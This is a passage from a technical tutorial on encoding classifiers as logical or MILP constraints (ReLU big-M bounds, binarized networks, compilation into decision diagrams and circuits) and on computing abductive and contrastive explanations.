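| (0,1) | −2 | 1 | −2 and 0 | −2 and 3 | impossible |
| (0,1) | −2 | 0 | −2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The 0/1 variable has opposite meanings in the two encodings. In Fischetti and Jo's encoding, z = 1 means the neuron outputs 0, while in Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, a = 1 means the neuron is active and passes its sum on. Anyone combining code or results from both has to flip the variable in one of them. In Fischetti and Jo's encoding, setting z = 1 for a neuron known to be always active would rule out every real input.

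If the sum is exactly 0, as at (1,1), the 0/1 variable can take either value, and both give the output 0. The extra solution is harmless in a search, but it would change a count of solutions. Apart from this case, fixing the network's input determines all the other variables, layer by layer, as Fischetti and Jo note. Every input therefore extends to a solution with the right output, as a correct encoding requires.

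SMT solvers can handle the ReLU more directly. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an if-then-else term, "if v > 0 then v, else 0", which needs no bounds.

### Why the bounds matter

A MILP solver first solves a relaxation, an easier problem in which the 0/1 variables may take any value from 0 to 1. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. Otherwise the solver picks a 0/1 variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats this in each. Forty neurons have about 10¹² combinations of 0/1 values, so the running time depends on how many the relaxations let the solver exclude at once instead of trying each one.

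At (1,1) the sum is 0, so the true output is 0. The relaxed constraints only require y ≤ 2(1 − a) and y ≤ 3a. With a = 0.4, both allow y = 1.2. The next layer can then receive 1.2 instead of 0, and the solver has to branch on a to rule this out.

With lower bound l and upper bound u, the highest relaxed output is u(v − l)/(u − l). Bounds of −10 and 10 would also be valid for the example, but they would raise the highest output at (1,1) from 1.2 to 5. Bounds of −3 and 3, which keep the correct upper bound but set the lower one to its negative, would raise it to 1.5. Tjeng and colleagues tested this last simplification on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, mostly because computing bounds for later neurons took longer.

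A bound that is too tight is worse than a loose one, because it can let the solver prove false statements about the network. If the upper bound were 2 instead of 3, the input (1,0) would have no solution, since y would have to be at least 3 and at most 2. The formula would exclude every input with a sum above 2.

### How to compute the bounds

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which takes the best and worst case of each term separately. For the example neuron, 2x1 adds at most 2 and −3x2 at most 0, which gives the upper bound of 3. If the network's inputs vary independently, this method is exact in the first layer. In later layers it does not account for neurons sharing inputs.

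Suppose a second neuron has the sum 3x2 − 2x1, which also lies between −2 and 3. A neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs and subtracts 4. Interval arithmetic gives its sum a maximum of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. But the two neurons cannot both reach 3 on the same input, because the first does so only at (1,0) and the second only at (0,1). Maximizing the sum over the relaxed constraints of both neurons gives −1. The third neuron is therefore always inactive, so its output can be set to 0 without a 0/1 variable.

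This second method takes longer because it solves a linear program for each bound. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. Once a neuron is known to be always active or always inactive, the encoding no longer uses its bounds, so there is no reason to tighten them further.

Fischetti and Jo go further and keep the 0/1 variables as integers while computing bounds. Going layer by layer, they solve two MILP problems for each neuron that contain only the earlier layers, one to maximize y and one to maximize s. If the solver runs out of time, its proven upper limit is still a valid bound, whereas the best value it has found might be too low. The bounds depend only on the network and its input range, so later queries can reuse them. On their largest network, with 70 hidden neurons, the improved bounds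 raised the share of problems solved within five minutes from 7% to 67%, not counting the time to compute the bounds.

Bounds become much tighter if the question concerns only inputs near a given one. With x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at most 0.1, the example neuron's sum lies between 2.5 and 3, so y = v and the 0/1 variable is no longer needed. Tjeng and colleagues found that in one network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 on average could still switch on or off when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1. Such bounds are valid only for that neighbourhood. Fixing just a few features tightens the bounds less, because the others can still vary over their whole range.

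### Stronger inequalities

Tighter bounds cannot remove the 1.2 at (1,1), because −2 and 3 are already exact. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) traces this weakness to the big-M constraints, which use only the value of the sum and not the inputs that produced it.

The input (0.4, 0.6) also has the sum 0, and its relaxed output can also reach 1.2. No linear relaxation can lower this maximum, because any linear relaxation must allow all weighted averages of real input-output pairs. The input (0.4, 0.6) with output 1.2 is a weighted average of (1,0) with output 3 and (0,1) with output 0. The input (1,1) is a corner of the input range, so it is not an average of other inputs, and a linear relaxation could give its output exactly.

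Anderson and colleagues achieve this with additional inequalities. For each input, an inequality either keeps the input's actual value or replaces it with a limit on what it can contribute. The example has four upper limits on y:

| Inputs whose actual value remains | Inequality | Limit at (1,1) with a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | y ≤ 3a | 1.2 |
| both | y ≤ 2x1 − 3x2 + 1 + 2(1 − a) | 1.2 |
| x1 | y ≤ 2x1 + a | 2.4 |
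| x2 | y ≤ 3 − 3x2 | 0 |

The first two are the big-M constraints. The last one holds because x1 can add at most 2 to the sum, and it forces the correct output at (1,1) for every value of a. The four inequalities, together with y ≥ v and y ≥ 0, form what Anderson and colleagues call an ideal formulation, in which every corner of the relaxation has a whole-number value for the 0/1 variable.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, too many to list for a typical network. The solver therefore starts with the big-M version and adds an inequality only when the current relaxed solution violates it. It can find the most violated inequality in time linear in n, because each input's choice is independent of the others.

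An alternative formulation is as tight as big-M with added inequalities, but it copies the previous layer's outputs for every neuron, which makes the whole model much larger. In tests on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, the average solving time was 1,233 seconds for big-M alone, 890 for the version with copies and 174 for big-M with added inequalities. Both tighter formulations are ideal only for each neuron separately. Across a whole network, the relaxation can still allow combinations of neuron outputs that no single input produces, so the solver still has to branch.

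### "Some other class wins"

An entailment check needs the negated prediction, which for a network means that some rival's score reaches that of the predicted class. This is an "or" over all the rivals, and a MILP solver has no direct way to state an "or". Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, introduce one 0/1 selector per rival. If class 1 is the prediction and o1, o2 and o3 are the scores, the constraints are

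q2 = 1 → o1 ≤ o2, q3 = 1 → o1 ≤ o3, q2 + q3 ≥ 1

One-way constraints are enough here because the solver only needs to find one rival that beats class 1, so a selector can be 0 even if its rival also beats class 1. Many networks end with a softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, but the encoding can leave it out because the probabilities have the same order as the scores.

The big-M version again needs bounds. If o1 is at most 4, o2 at least 0 and o3 at least −2, the constraints become

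o1 − o2 ≤ 4(1 − q2), o1 − o3 ≤ 6(1 − q3), q2 + q3 ≥ 1

The relaxation is weak here too. With both selectors at 0.5, it allows class 1 to lead the second class by 2 points and the third by 3, even though neither rival wins.

Carvalho and colleagues count a tie between the predicted class and a rival as a counterexample, as the MaxSAT method for tree ensembles does. Tjeng and colleagues require the rival's score to be strictly higher, so their check can declare a prediction safe even though an allowed change produces a tie, and the guarantee then depends on how the program breaks ties.

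### Comparing the two encodings

Carvalho and colleagues compared the indicator encoding of Fischetti and Jo with the big-M encoding of Tjeng and colleagues on the task of explaining predictions. For a network with n inputs, K classes and N hidden neurons, the complete query has the following size:

| | Indicator encoding | Big-M encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Real variables | n + K + 2N | n + K + N |
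| 0/1 variables | N + K − 1 | N + K − 1 |
| Constraints | n + 2K + 5N | n + 2K + 4N |
| Total for n = 13, K = 2, N = 40 | 95 real, 41 0/1, 217 constraints | 55 real, 41 0/1, 177 constraints |

The difference is one slack variable and one constraint per hidden neuron, while the number of 0/1 variables is the same.

The main experiment used 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and 156 to 691 instances. For each dataset, Carvalho and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and explained every instance with the MILP solver CPLEX. They rescaled continuous features to between 0 and 1 but did not rescale whole-number features, because the solver could then have treated them as continuous and considered values that cannot occur. The building time includes the time spent computing the bounds.

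| Dataset (features) | Building, indicator (s) | Building, big-M (s) | One explanation, indicator (s) | One explanation, big-M (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 2.98 | 2.67 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| glass (9) | 4.25 | 3.86 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| glass2 (9) | 3.45 | 3.02 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| cleve (13) | 4.26 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| cleveland (13) | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 3.76 | 3.06 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
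| australian (14) | 3.20 | 3.14 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| voting (16) | 3.62 | 3.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| hepatitis (19) | 5.66 | 5.28 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| spect (22) | 4.81 | 5.74 | 2.64 | 3.21 |
| auto (25) | 6.86 | 6.62 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| backache (32) | 5.04 | 4.78 | 11.44 | 11.39 |

The big-M encoding was faster to build on 11 of the 12 datasets, by up to 18% (on heart-statlog), but took 19% longer on spect. The indicator encoding had the lower average explanation time on seven datasets and the big-M encoding on three, but the differences were small compared with the variation between instances.

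The similar explanation times are not very surprising. Replacing s with y − v and z with 1 − a turns the indicator encoding into the big-M encoding, provided that the solver converts the indicator constraints with the same bounds. Both versions then have the same relaxation, and the slack variables make the encoding larger without adding any choices.

Carvalho and colleagues also report a saving of up to 16% in overall time, meaning the time to build the encoding plus the average time for one explanation. But a user builds the encoding once and may then explain many instances. On the cleveland data, the big-M encoding takes 0.71 seconds less to build but 0.13 seconds more per explanation, so at these averages it is slower overall after six explanations.

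A second experiment varied the size of the network on the voting data. With one hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, the big-M encoding produced explanations about 8% to 41% faster. With two hidden layers of 10 to 40 neurons each, the two encodings performed about equally.

### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, the weights and the outputs of the hidden neurons are all +1 or −1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to write such a network exactly as a Boolean formula. A neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum plus its bias is at least 0.

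Each input that agrees with its weight, meaning that both are +1 or both are −1, adds 1 to the sum, and each input that disagrees subtracts 1. With five inputs and k agreements, the sum is k − (5 − k) = 2k − 5. If the bias is −2, the neuron fires when 2k − 7 ≥ 0, which requires at least four agreements. Let xj be 1 when input j is +1 and 0 when it is −1. For the weights +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, the neuron becomes a reified count:

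y ↔ (x1 + ¬x2 + x3 + x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 4)

A binarized neuron with real-valued parameters can still be written as a logical constraint. Binarized networks usually rescale each sum by batch normalization before taking its sign. In one example from Narodytska and colleagues, the neuron has weights +1 and −1, bias −0.5 and four further parameters for rescaling. It fires when x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27, where each input is +1 or −1. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron fires unless the first input is −1 and the second is +1. In 0/1 variables, this is y ↔ (x1 ∨ ¬x2). If the rescaling factor is negative, the inequality reverses and the neuron fires when few enough inputs agree with their weights.

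To use a SAT solver, the encoder must convert the count into clauses. "At least four of five" needs 15 clauses. Ten require an agreement in every pair of inputs when y is true, and five make y true when there are any four agreements. A neuron that needs 51 agreements out of 100 would take about 10²⁹ clauses in each direction, so the encoder uses auxiliary variables to count them, as it does for the votes of a random forest.

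Narodytska and colleagues encode the predicted class using a variable for each pair of classes, which is 1 exactly when the first class scores at least as high as the second. A class is the output if it wins all its comparisons. This takes more variables than one selector per rival class, but the same formula works for any predicted class, which is useful for checking whether two networks always agree.

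### The large-M weakness

MILP solvers can also handle binarized networks, but the relaxation is especially weak. If k is the number of agreements, the five-input neuron becomes

k ≥ 4y, k ≤ 3 + 2y

With three agreements the correct output is 0, but the relaxation allows any y up to 0.75. The relaxation is even looser for the neuron that needs 51 of 100 agreements. At 50 agreements its relaxed output can be anything from 0 to 0.98, and at 51 anything from 0.02 to 1. Near the threshold, the relaxation therefore barely restricts the neuron's output, and the next layer takes these uncertain values as inputs.

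Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, measured the effect on nine digit classifiers. Their solver maximizes another class's lead over the predicted class, allowing only small changes to the image. They calculated the gap between the relaxation's maximum and the best feasible solution found, as a percentage of the largest lead that any pattern in the last hidden layer could produce. The average gap ranged from 116% to 180% across the networks.

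Their first remedy is to fix neurons that cannot switch. They work through the layers in order, maximizing and minimizing each neuron's sum over an outer approximation of what the previous layer can produce. If the neuron always fires or never fires, its variable becomes a constant. Each of these optimization problems involves only one layer and no big-M constraints, so it is much easier to solve than the full problem.

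The second remedy looks for pairs of neurons that restrict each other. Suppose neuron A fires when at least four of five inputs are +1, and neuron B fires when at least four inputs agree with the weights +1, −1, −1, −1, +1. If A fires, at most one input is −1, so B has at most three agreements and cannot fire. The solver can then use the inequality yA + yB ≤ 1. When all five inputs are +1, the big-M relaxation allows yA = 1 and yB = 0.5, but the new inequality forces yB to its correct value of 0. For other pairs, the constraint may be that at least one neuron fires, or that if the first fires, so does the second. Each of these constraints is a two-literal clause, although Kim and Luedtke find them by solving small optimization problems.

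Fixing neurons reduced the average gaps to between 33% and 109%, and adding the pair inequalities reduced them to between 14% and 32%. With both changes, the solver settled 431 of 445 test cases within an hour, compared with 376 without them. Kim and Luedtke also tried inequalities, developed earlier by Han and Gómez, that describe each neuron as tightly as possible. These barely changed the gaps and made solving slower. Tightening neurons one at a time therefore helped little for binarized networks, unlike in Anderson and colleagues' results for ReLU networks.

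Kim and Luedtke also put the choice of rival into the optimization problem, with one selector per class, instead of solving a separate problem for each of the nine rival digits. The lead then contains products of selectors and neuron outputs. Each factor is 0 or 1, so a new 0/1 variable can represent each product. The combined problem took between a third and a sixth of the time on most networks.

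### Quantized networks and sigmoids

A quantized network allows more than two output levels. Kovásznai and colleagues give an example with the levels −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, separated by thresholds at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Each neuron gets one Boolean variable per threshold, which is 1 exactly when the neuron's rescaled sum reaches that threshold. If three of the four variables are 1, the output is 0.5. If the weights are −1, 0 or 1, the neuron becomes four reified counts over the same inputs, each with a different minimum, and inputs with weight 0 are left out.

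Sigmoids are smooth S-shaped activations, so no finite set of linear pieces describes them exactly. If a sigmoid appears only at the output of a two-class network, the encoding can leave it out, because the output is at least 0.5 exactly when the sigmoid's input is at least 0. For sigmoids in hidden layers, exact constraints require exponentials, and these make it harder to tell whether a solver can always decide the question.

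The usual alternative is to enclose the activation curve between straight lines, as Kolárik and colleagues also do for activations that are not piecewise linear. For a sum t between 0 and 2, the standard sigmoid lies above the line 0.5 + 0.190t and below the line 0.534 + 0.197t. At t = 1 the true output is 0.731, but these lines allow any value from 0.690 to 0.731. The formula therefore has some wrong solutions in addition to all the correct ones. Anything proved from it still holds for the network, but a counterexample may be one of the wrong solutions, so the user has to check each one by running the network on it.

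## When can a classifier be compiled into a circuit that answers questions quickly?

Knowledge compilation translates a classifier once into a diagram or circuit with a restricted structure, which can then answer many queries in time polynomial in its size. The difficult computation happens during the translation, which is worthwhile only if the circuit is small enough to store and users ask enough questions of it. A solver instead starts every query from the same constraints, and any query may take exponential time. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, call the first strategy "compilation-based" and the second "oracle-based", where the oracle is the solver.

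### A decision diagram for the loan example

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) resembles a decision tree, but it tests the features in the same order on every path, and separate paths can lead to the same node. The loan classifier from the first section approves an applicant if (x1 and x2) or x3 holds. In the order x1, x2, x3, its diagram has three nodes:

| Node | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
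|---|---|---|
| x1 (steady job) | x3 | x2 |
| x2 (little debt) | x3 | approve |
| x3 (guarantor) | reject | approve |

A tree would need two copies of the x3 test, one for applicants without a job and one for applicants with a job and debts. The diagram merges the copies because the rest of the decision is the same for both groups.

To check whether a guarantor forces approval, we redirect the 0-branch of x3 to the target of its 1-branch. Every path then ends in "approve", so a guarantor does force approval. To check a steady job, we instead redirect the 0-branch of x1 to x2. The path with x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 still ends in "reject", so a steady job alone does not force approval.

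Merging identical nodes and deleting nodes whose two branches lead to the same node gives a reduced OBDD. For a fixed variable order, every function has exactly one reduced OBDD. Two classifiers with the same features therefore agree on all inputs exactly when their reduced OBDDs under the same order are identical.

### Which property makes which query fast

An OBDD is a special case of a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which negation applies only to single variables. A node that tests x and leads to f if x = 1 and to g if x = 0 is the circuit (x ∧ f) ∨ (¬x ∧ g), where ∧ means "and". Less restricted circuits can be much smaller, but they allow fewer kinds of queries to be answered quickly.

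A circuit is decomposable, or a DNNF (decomposable negation normal form), if the parts of every "and" share no variables. Any solution of one part is then compatible with any solution of the others, whereas formulas that share variables can each have a solution and still contradict each other, as x1 and ¬x1 do. A single pass through a decomposable circuit therefore determines whether it has a solution.

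The formula (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3 is already decomposable. Decomposability is enough to check quickly whether some feature values force rejection, because we can fix those values and see whether any approved input remains. Checking whether they force approval is harder, because it requires showing that every remaining input is approved.

Determinism makes this second check fast too. A circuit is deterministic if at most one part of every "or" is true for any input, so that we can count solutions by adding up the parts. The loan formula fails this condition. Two inputs satisfy x1 ∧ x2 and four satisfy x3, but only five satisfy the whole formula, because (1,1,1) satisfies both parts. A deterministic version is

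(x1 ∧ x2) ∨ ((¬x1 ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x2)) ∧ x3)

Its two parts have two and three solutions, which gives the correct total of five. With x3 fixed at 1, they have one and three solutions, so all four inputs with x3 = 1 are approved, and having a guarantor is enough for approval.

Circuits with both properties are called d-DNNFs. Huang and colleagues prove that finding one minimal explanation of a decision takes polynomial time on a d-DNNF, because it requires only one such check per feature. Their method for listing more explanations still calls a SAT solver once per explanation.

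The deterministic circuit above is also a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An OBDD branches on one variable at a time, while an SDD can branch on a formula over a group of variables. Here one branch covers the inputs where "x1 and x2" holds, and the other covers the rest. All branching must follow one fixed, nested grouping of the variables. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, note that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs.

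| Form | Restriction | What becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | parts of an "and" share no variables | finding out whether any input gets class 1 |
| d-DNNF | also, parts of an "or" exclude each other | counting the inputs in class 1, checking whether all inputs are in it |
| SDD | also, one fixed grouping of the variables | negating a circuit, joining two circuits with "and" or "or" |
| OBDD | also, one variable at a time in a fixed order | much the same as for an SDD, but the diagram may be larger |

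### A probabilistic classifier becomes a diagram

Shih and colleagues illustrate compilation with Chan and Darwiche's pregnancy classifier, which uses a urine test, a blood test and a scan. It answers "yes" if the probability of pregnancy given the results is at least 90%.

A naive Bayes classifier assumes that the test results are independent once we know whether the patient is pregnant. Each result then multiplies the odds of pregnancy by a fixed ratio, its probability if the patient is pregnant divided by its probability if not. Taking logarithms turns these products into a sum. The prior probability of 0.87 gives odds of 0.87/0.13, whose natural logarithm is 1.901. A probability of 90% gives odds of 9, whose logarithm is 2.197. A positive urine test adds ln(0.73/0.107) = 1.920 to the log-odds.

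| Test | Positive if pregnant | Positive if not pregnant | Weight of a positive result | Weight of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | 0.73 | 0.107 | 1.920 | −1.196 |
| Blood | 0.64 | 0.106 | 1.798 | −0.910 |
| Scan | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.500 | −2.293 |

Let the indicator variables u, b and s be 1 when the urine test, blood test and scan are positive. The answer is "yes" exactly when

1.901 + 1.920u − 1.196(1 − u) + 1.798b − 0.910(1 − b) + 4.500s − 2.293(1 − s) ≥ 2.197

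Collecting the constants on the right gives

3.12u + 2.71b + 6.79s ≥ 4.69

The classifier predicts pregnancy exactly when the scan is positive or the urine and blood tests are both positive. Its decision function is therefore (u ∧ b) ∨ s. This is the loan function with different variable names, so the three-node diagram above also represents the pregnancy classifier.

With more features, the function is no longer obvious from the inequality. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm adds the weights one test at a time and merges nodes when the remaining decision is the same. After the urine and blood tests, the running total is 5.619, 2.912, 2.503 or −0.205. A total of at least 4.490 gives "yes" even if the scan is negative. A total from −2.303 up to, but not including, 4.490 gives "yes" only if the scan is positive, so the last three totals can share one scan node. After a negative urine test, both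 blood results lead to this node, so the diagram skips the blood test.

The diagram contains no probabilities, and different networks can compile to the same diagram. For example, Chan and Darwiche show that every decision stays the same if a better urine test misses 10% of pregnancies instead of 27% and gives false alarms in 5% of cases instead of 10.7%.

The diagram also cannot show how close a decision was. With positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, the probability of pregnancy is about 96.5%, and with three positive results it is over 99.99%, but the diagram outputs "yes" for both. Changing the threshold requires compiling a new diagram. At 50%, for example, any one positive test would be enough for a "yes".

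### Translations that keep the probabilities

Indicator variables have a separate use in computing probabilities. Darwiche's network polynomial has one indicator for every value of every variable, including the class, and one parameter for every entry in the network's probability tables. For pregnancy and the urine test alone, let p and n indicate "pregnant" and "not pregnant", and let u and v indicate a positive and a negative test. The polynomial is

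0.87 · 0.73 · pu + 0.87 · 0.27 · pv + 0.13 · 0.107 · nu + 0.13 · 0.893 · nv

To enter a positive urine test, we set v to 0 and the other indicators to 1. The result, 0.649, is the probability of a positive test. Setting n to 0 as well gives 0.635, the probability of both a positive test and pregnancy. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 97.9% probability of pregnancy after a positive test. The polynomial has one term for every combination of values, but a circuit that factors out common parts can be far smaller.

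Weighted model counting does the same calculation with a logical formula. Each solution is weighted by the product of the probabilities that apply to it, and the answer is the sum of these weights. *Weighted Positive Binary Decision Diagrams for Exact Probabilistic Inference* (Dal and Lucas, 2016) uses one indicator per value, constraints that make exactly one indicator true for each variable, and one weighted clause per table entry. Equal entries in a table share a weight. In the paper's example, one variable has two equally likely values, and another has three values with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 regardless of the first variable's value. The two tables have eight entries but need only three weights. Dal and Lucas also build the exactly-one constraints into the compiler instead of writing them out as clauses. On more than 30 networks, their circuits were on average 60% smaller than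 those from ordinary OBDDs.

A weighted formula does not by itself encode the classifier, because getting the classifier's answer also requires adding the weights and comparing the result with the threshold. For a positive urine test, for example, the formula has one solution with pregnancy and one without, and only their weights differ.

### What limits the size of a diagram

For naive Bayes classifiers with n binary features, Chan and Darwiche prove that the diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. After k tests there are 2^k possible paths, so that level has at most 2^k nodes. The earlier results affect the rest of the decision only through their running total. As this total rises, each of the 2^(n−k) possible sets of remaining results switches from "no" to "yes" once, so the level also needs at most 2^(n−k) + 1 nodes, one for each different decision function. When only the scan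 remains, these functions are "always no", "follow the scan" and "always yes". Thirty features therefore need at most about 98,000 nodes, compared with about a billion possible inputs. With 60 features, the bound is over three billion nodes.

Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD is NP-hard. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Give each number a feature that adds the number to a total when it is 1 and subtracts it when it is 0. An equal split exists exactly when some input has a total of zero. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the total, so exactly half the inputs have a positive total if there is no equal split, and fewer than half do if there is one. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, only three of the eight inputs have a positive total, because 1 + 2 = 3.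 Counting these inputs takes time linear in the size of the OBDD, so a fast compiler would make it possible to solve the splitting problem quickly.

The difficulty of compilation depends on the precision of the weights. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, an OBDD needs at most on the order of nW nodes, because only a limited number of running totals are possible. Real weights first need scaling and rounding, as in the rule-ensemble encoding, so the diagram may represent a slightly different classifier.

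The order of the variables can matter even more. The earlier function, which is 1 when both features are 1 in at least one of 20 separate pairs, has an OBDD with 40 nodes if the order keeps each pair together. If the order instead puts the first feature of every pair before all the second features, the OBDD has to distinguish about a million combinations of first features and grows to more than two million nodes.

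### Sizes for Bayesian networks

Shih and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier predicts a US representative's party from 16 votes. Its OBDD has 630 nodes and covers all 65,536 possible voting records.

In more general Bayesian networks, features can depend on each other through intermediate variables, so a single running total no longer summarizes the earlier results. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) divides the features into groups that are independent of each other given a few linking variables. After fixing the features in some groups, the algorithm compares the classes for every combination of values of the linking variables. If a rival is at least as likely as the target class in every combination, the remaining features cannot make the target class win, so the algorithm stops exploring that branch. It also stops if the target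 class beats all its rivals in every combination.

Zhang and Darwiche tested the algorithm on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features and a limit of four hours each. It completed 492, compared with 166 for the best earlier compiler. On one problem with 22 binary features, compilation time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the circuit had 2,453 nodes and covered about 4.2 million possible inputs. The new algorithm also handles more than two classes, which the earlier one could not.

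Zhang and Darwiche use circuits in which the parts of every "or" share no variables, whereas decomposability requires this of every "and". A program can use such a circuit to compute, in linear time, a formula that contains all minimal explanations of a decision. To build the circuit, they compile the inputs outside the class into a decomposable circuit and then negate it, which turns every "and" into an "or".

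### Sizes for binarized networks

A neuron with 0/1 inputs and a 0/1 output also compares a weighted sum with a constant, so the naive Bayes method applies to it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a neuron fires if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. When C is 0, it fires if either A or B is 1, and when C is 1, it fires only if both are.

Connecting the circuits of the individual neurons gives a circuit for the whole network, but this circuit is usually not decomposable, because different neurons use the same inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore rebuild it gate by gate as an SDD, starting from the inputs. Joining two SDDs takes polynomial time, but a long sequence of joins can take exponential time, because each result may be larger than the last.

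Small neural networks that classify black-and-white images of 256 pixels have been compiled into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs). Each network had two filter layers, which reduced the image to a 7 × 7 and then a 3 × 3 grid, and a single output neuron. A network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 with 98.74% accuracy became an SDD with 5,900 nodes. Two networks with the same architecture, trained to tell 1 from 2, became SDDs with 1,298 and 203 nodes. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the learned weights as well as the architecture.

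A single neuron connected to all 256 pixels was harder to compile. Shi and colleagues trained ten such neurons to distinguish 0 from 1, each from different starting weights, and truncated the trained weights to various numbers of digits. With two digits of precision, the neurons averaged 98.6% accuracy. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory.

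### Sizes for random forests

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compile majority-vote forests in two steps. In the first, they turn each tree into a circuit and feed these circuits into a sorting network, which is also used to count votes in SAT encodings. Each comparator in the network takes two circuits and returns their "or" and their "and". The result is a circuit over the features alone, without auxiliary variables. This first step took at most 324 seconds on their datasets, even for 1,000 trees.

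The trees share features, however, so the circuit does not yet make queries fast. The second step replaces every "or" and "and" with an operation on decision graphs that removes any test result already ruled out earlier on the path. This is where the circuits can grow. The trees in the table have a depth of at most four, and the circuit sizes and times are averages per class:

| Dataset (features) | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes after step 1 | Nodes after step 2 | Time for tractable circuit (s) |
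|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 (10) | 100 | 2,904 | 2,062 | 22 | 0.5 |
| iris (4) | 100 | 1,084 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 |
| shuttle (9) | 50 | 1,294 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 |
| segment (19) | 12 | 272 | 1,277 | 270,979 | 116 |
| ann-thyroid (21) | 100 | 2,092 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| wine-recog (13) | 25 | 403 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |

The number of trees in a forest is a poor predictor of the compiled circuit's size. A forest of 100 trees over the four iris measurements compiles to 119 nodes, because many of the trees repeat similar distinctions, while the wine forest has only 25 trees but compiles to more than 2.5 million nodes.

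### Compile or solve?

Marques-Silva argues in *Trustable Explainable AI* that compilation scales badly for complex models. Researchers who favour compilation largely accept this. Ji and Darwiche write that SAT and MaxSAT methods handle forests with more trees, and Shi and colleagues describe SAT-based approaches as inherently more scalable. Critics of compilation also accept that finished circuits are useful, and Marques-Silva co-authored the proof that explanations can be computed in polynomial time on d-DNNFs. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a circuit is worth the computation needed to build it.

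One argument for compilation is that the circuit can be reused for many questions. Compiling all three classes of the ann-thyroid forest takes about 6,700 seconds. If a solver needed a tenth of a second per question, compilation would save time only after about 67,000 questions, even if the circuit answered instantly. For the iris forest, the same calculation gives about 120 questions.

Circuits can also answer questions that a single solver call cannot. A solver can find the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the class of one image, but averaging this number over all 2²⁵⁶ images requires counting. Circuits make it easier to list every minimal explanation of a decision. For the wine forest, listing about 40 explanations per decision took 1.3 seconds on average. The list can be long, though. A forest of only 16 trees over 34 features had an average of 761 explanations per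 decision, and listing them took 77 seconds.

The two strategies can be combined. In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) compile a network into a decision diagram and then encode the diagram as clauses, with variables for its nodes and edges. The compilation can still take exponential time, but it removes the probabilities, so an ordinary SAT solver can check the classifier. Stepka and colleagues give the solver three copies of the formula to check whether raising one feature step by step can change the decision and then change it back.

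## How does a formula explain a single prediction?

A loan applicant may want to know why the model rejected the application and what would have changed the result. A solver can answer both questions with entailment checks on the classifier's formula.

An abductive explanation (AXp) gives a reason for the prediction. It is a set of features whose values guarantee the class, with no feature to spare. Let v be the input, c its class and κ(x) the class of any input x. A set S of features is sufficient if

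for every input x: if xi = vi for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

An AXp is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when we remove any of its features. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as an irreducible answer to a "Why?" question. Other papers call it a sufficient reason or a PI-explanation. "PI" stands for "prime implicant", a conjunction of conditions that guarantees that a formula is true and has no superfluous conditions.

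A contrastive explanation (CXp) gives a way to change the prediction. It is a set Y of features for which

there is an input x with xi = vi for all i outside Y and κ(x) ≠ c,

and no smaller part of Y has this property. The input x is called a witness. Some papers use the name "necessary reason" for a CXp.

The applicant (1,0,0) has a steady job, debts and no guarantor, and the model rejects the application. The only AXp is {2,3}, because the model rejects anyone with debts and no guarantor, whether or not they have a steady job. The CXps are {2} and {3}, because either clearing the debts or finding a guarantor would lead to approval.

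An AXp starts from one input, but its guarantee covers all inputs that share the chosen values. The AXp {2,3} therefore also holds for the unemployed applicant (0,0,0). *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) contrasts AXps with heuristic tools such as Anchors. These tools explore inputs near the given one, so an input they did not try can contradict their rules.

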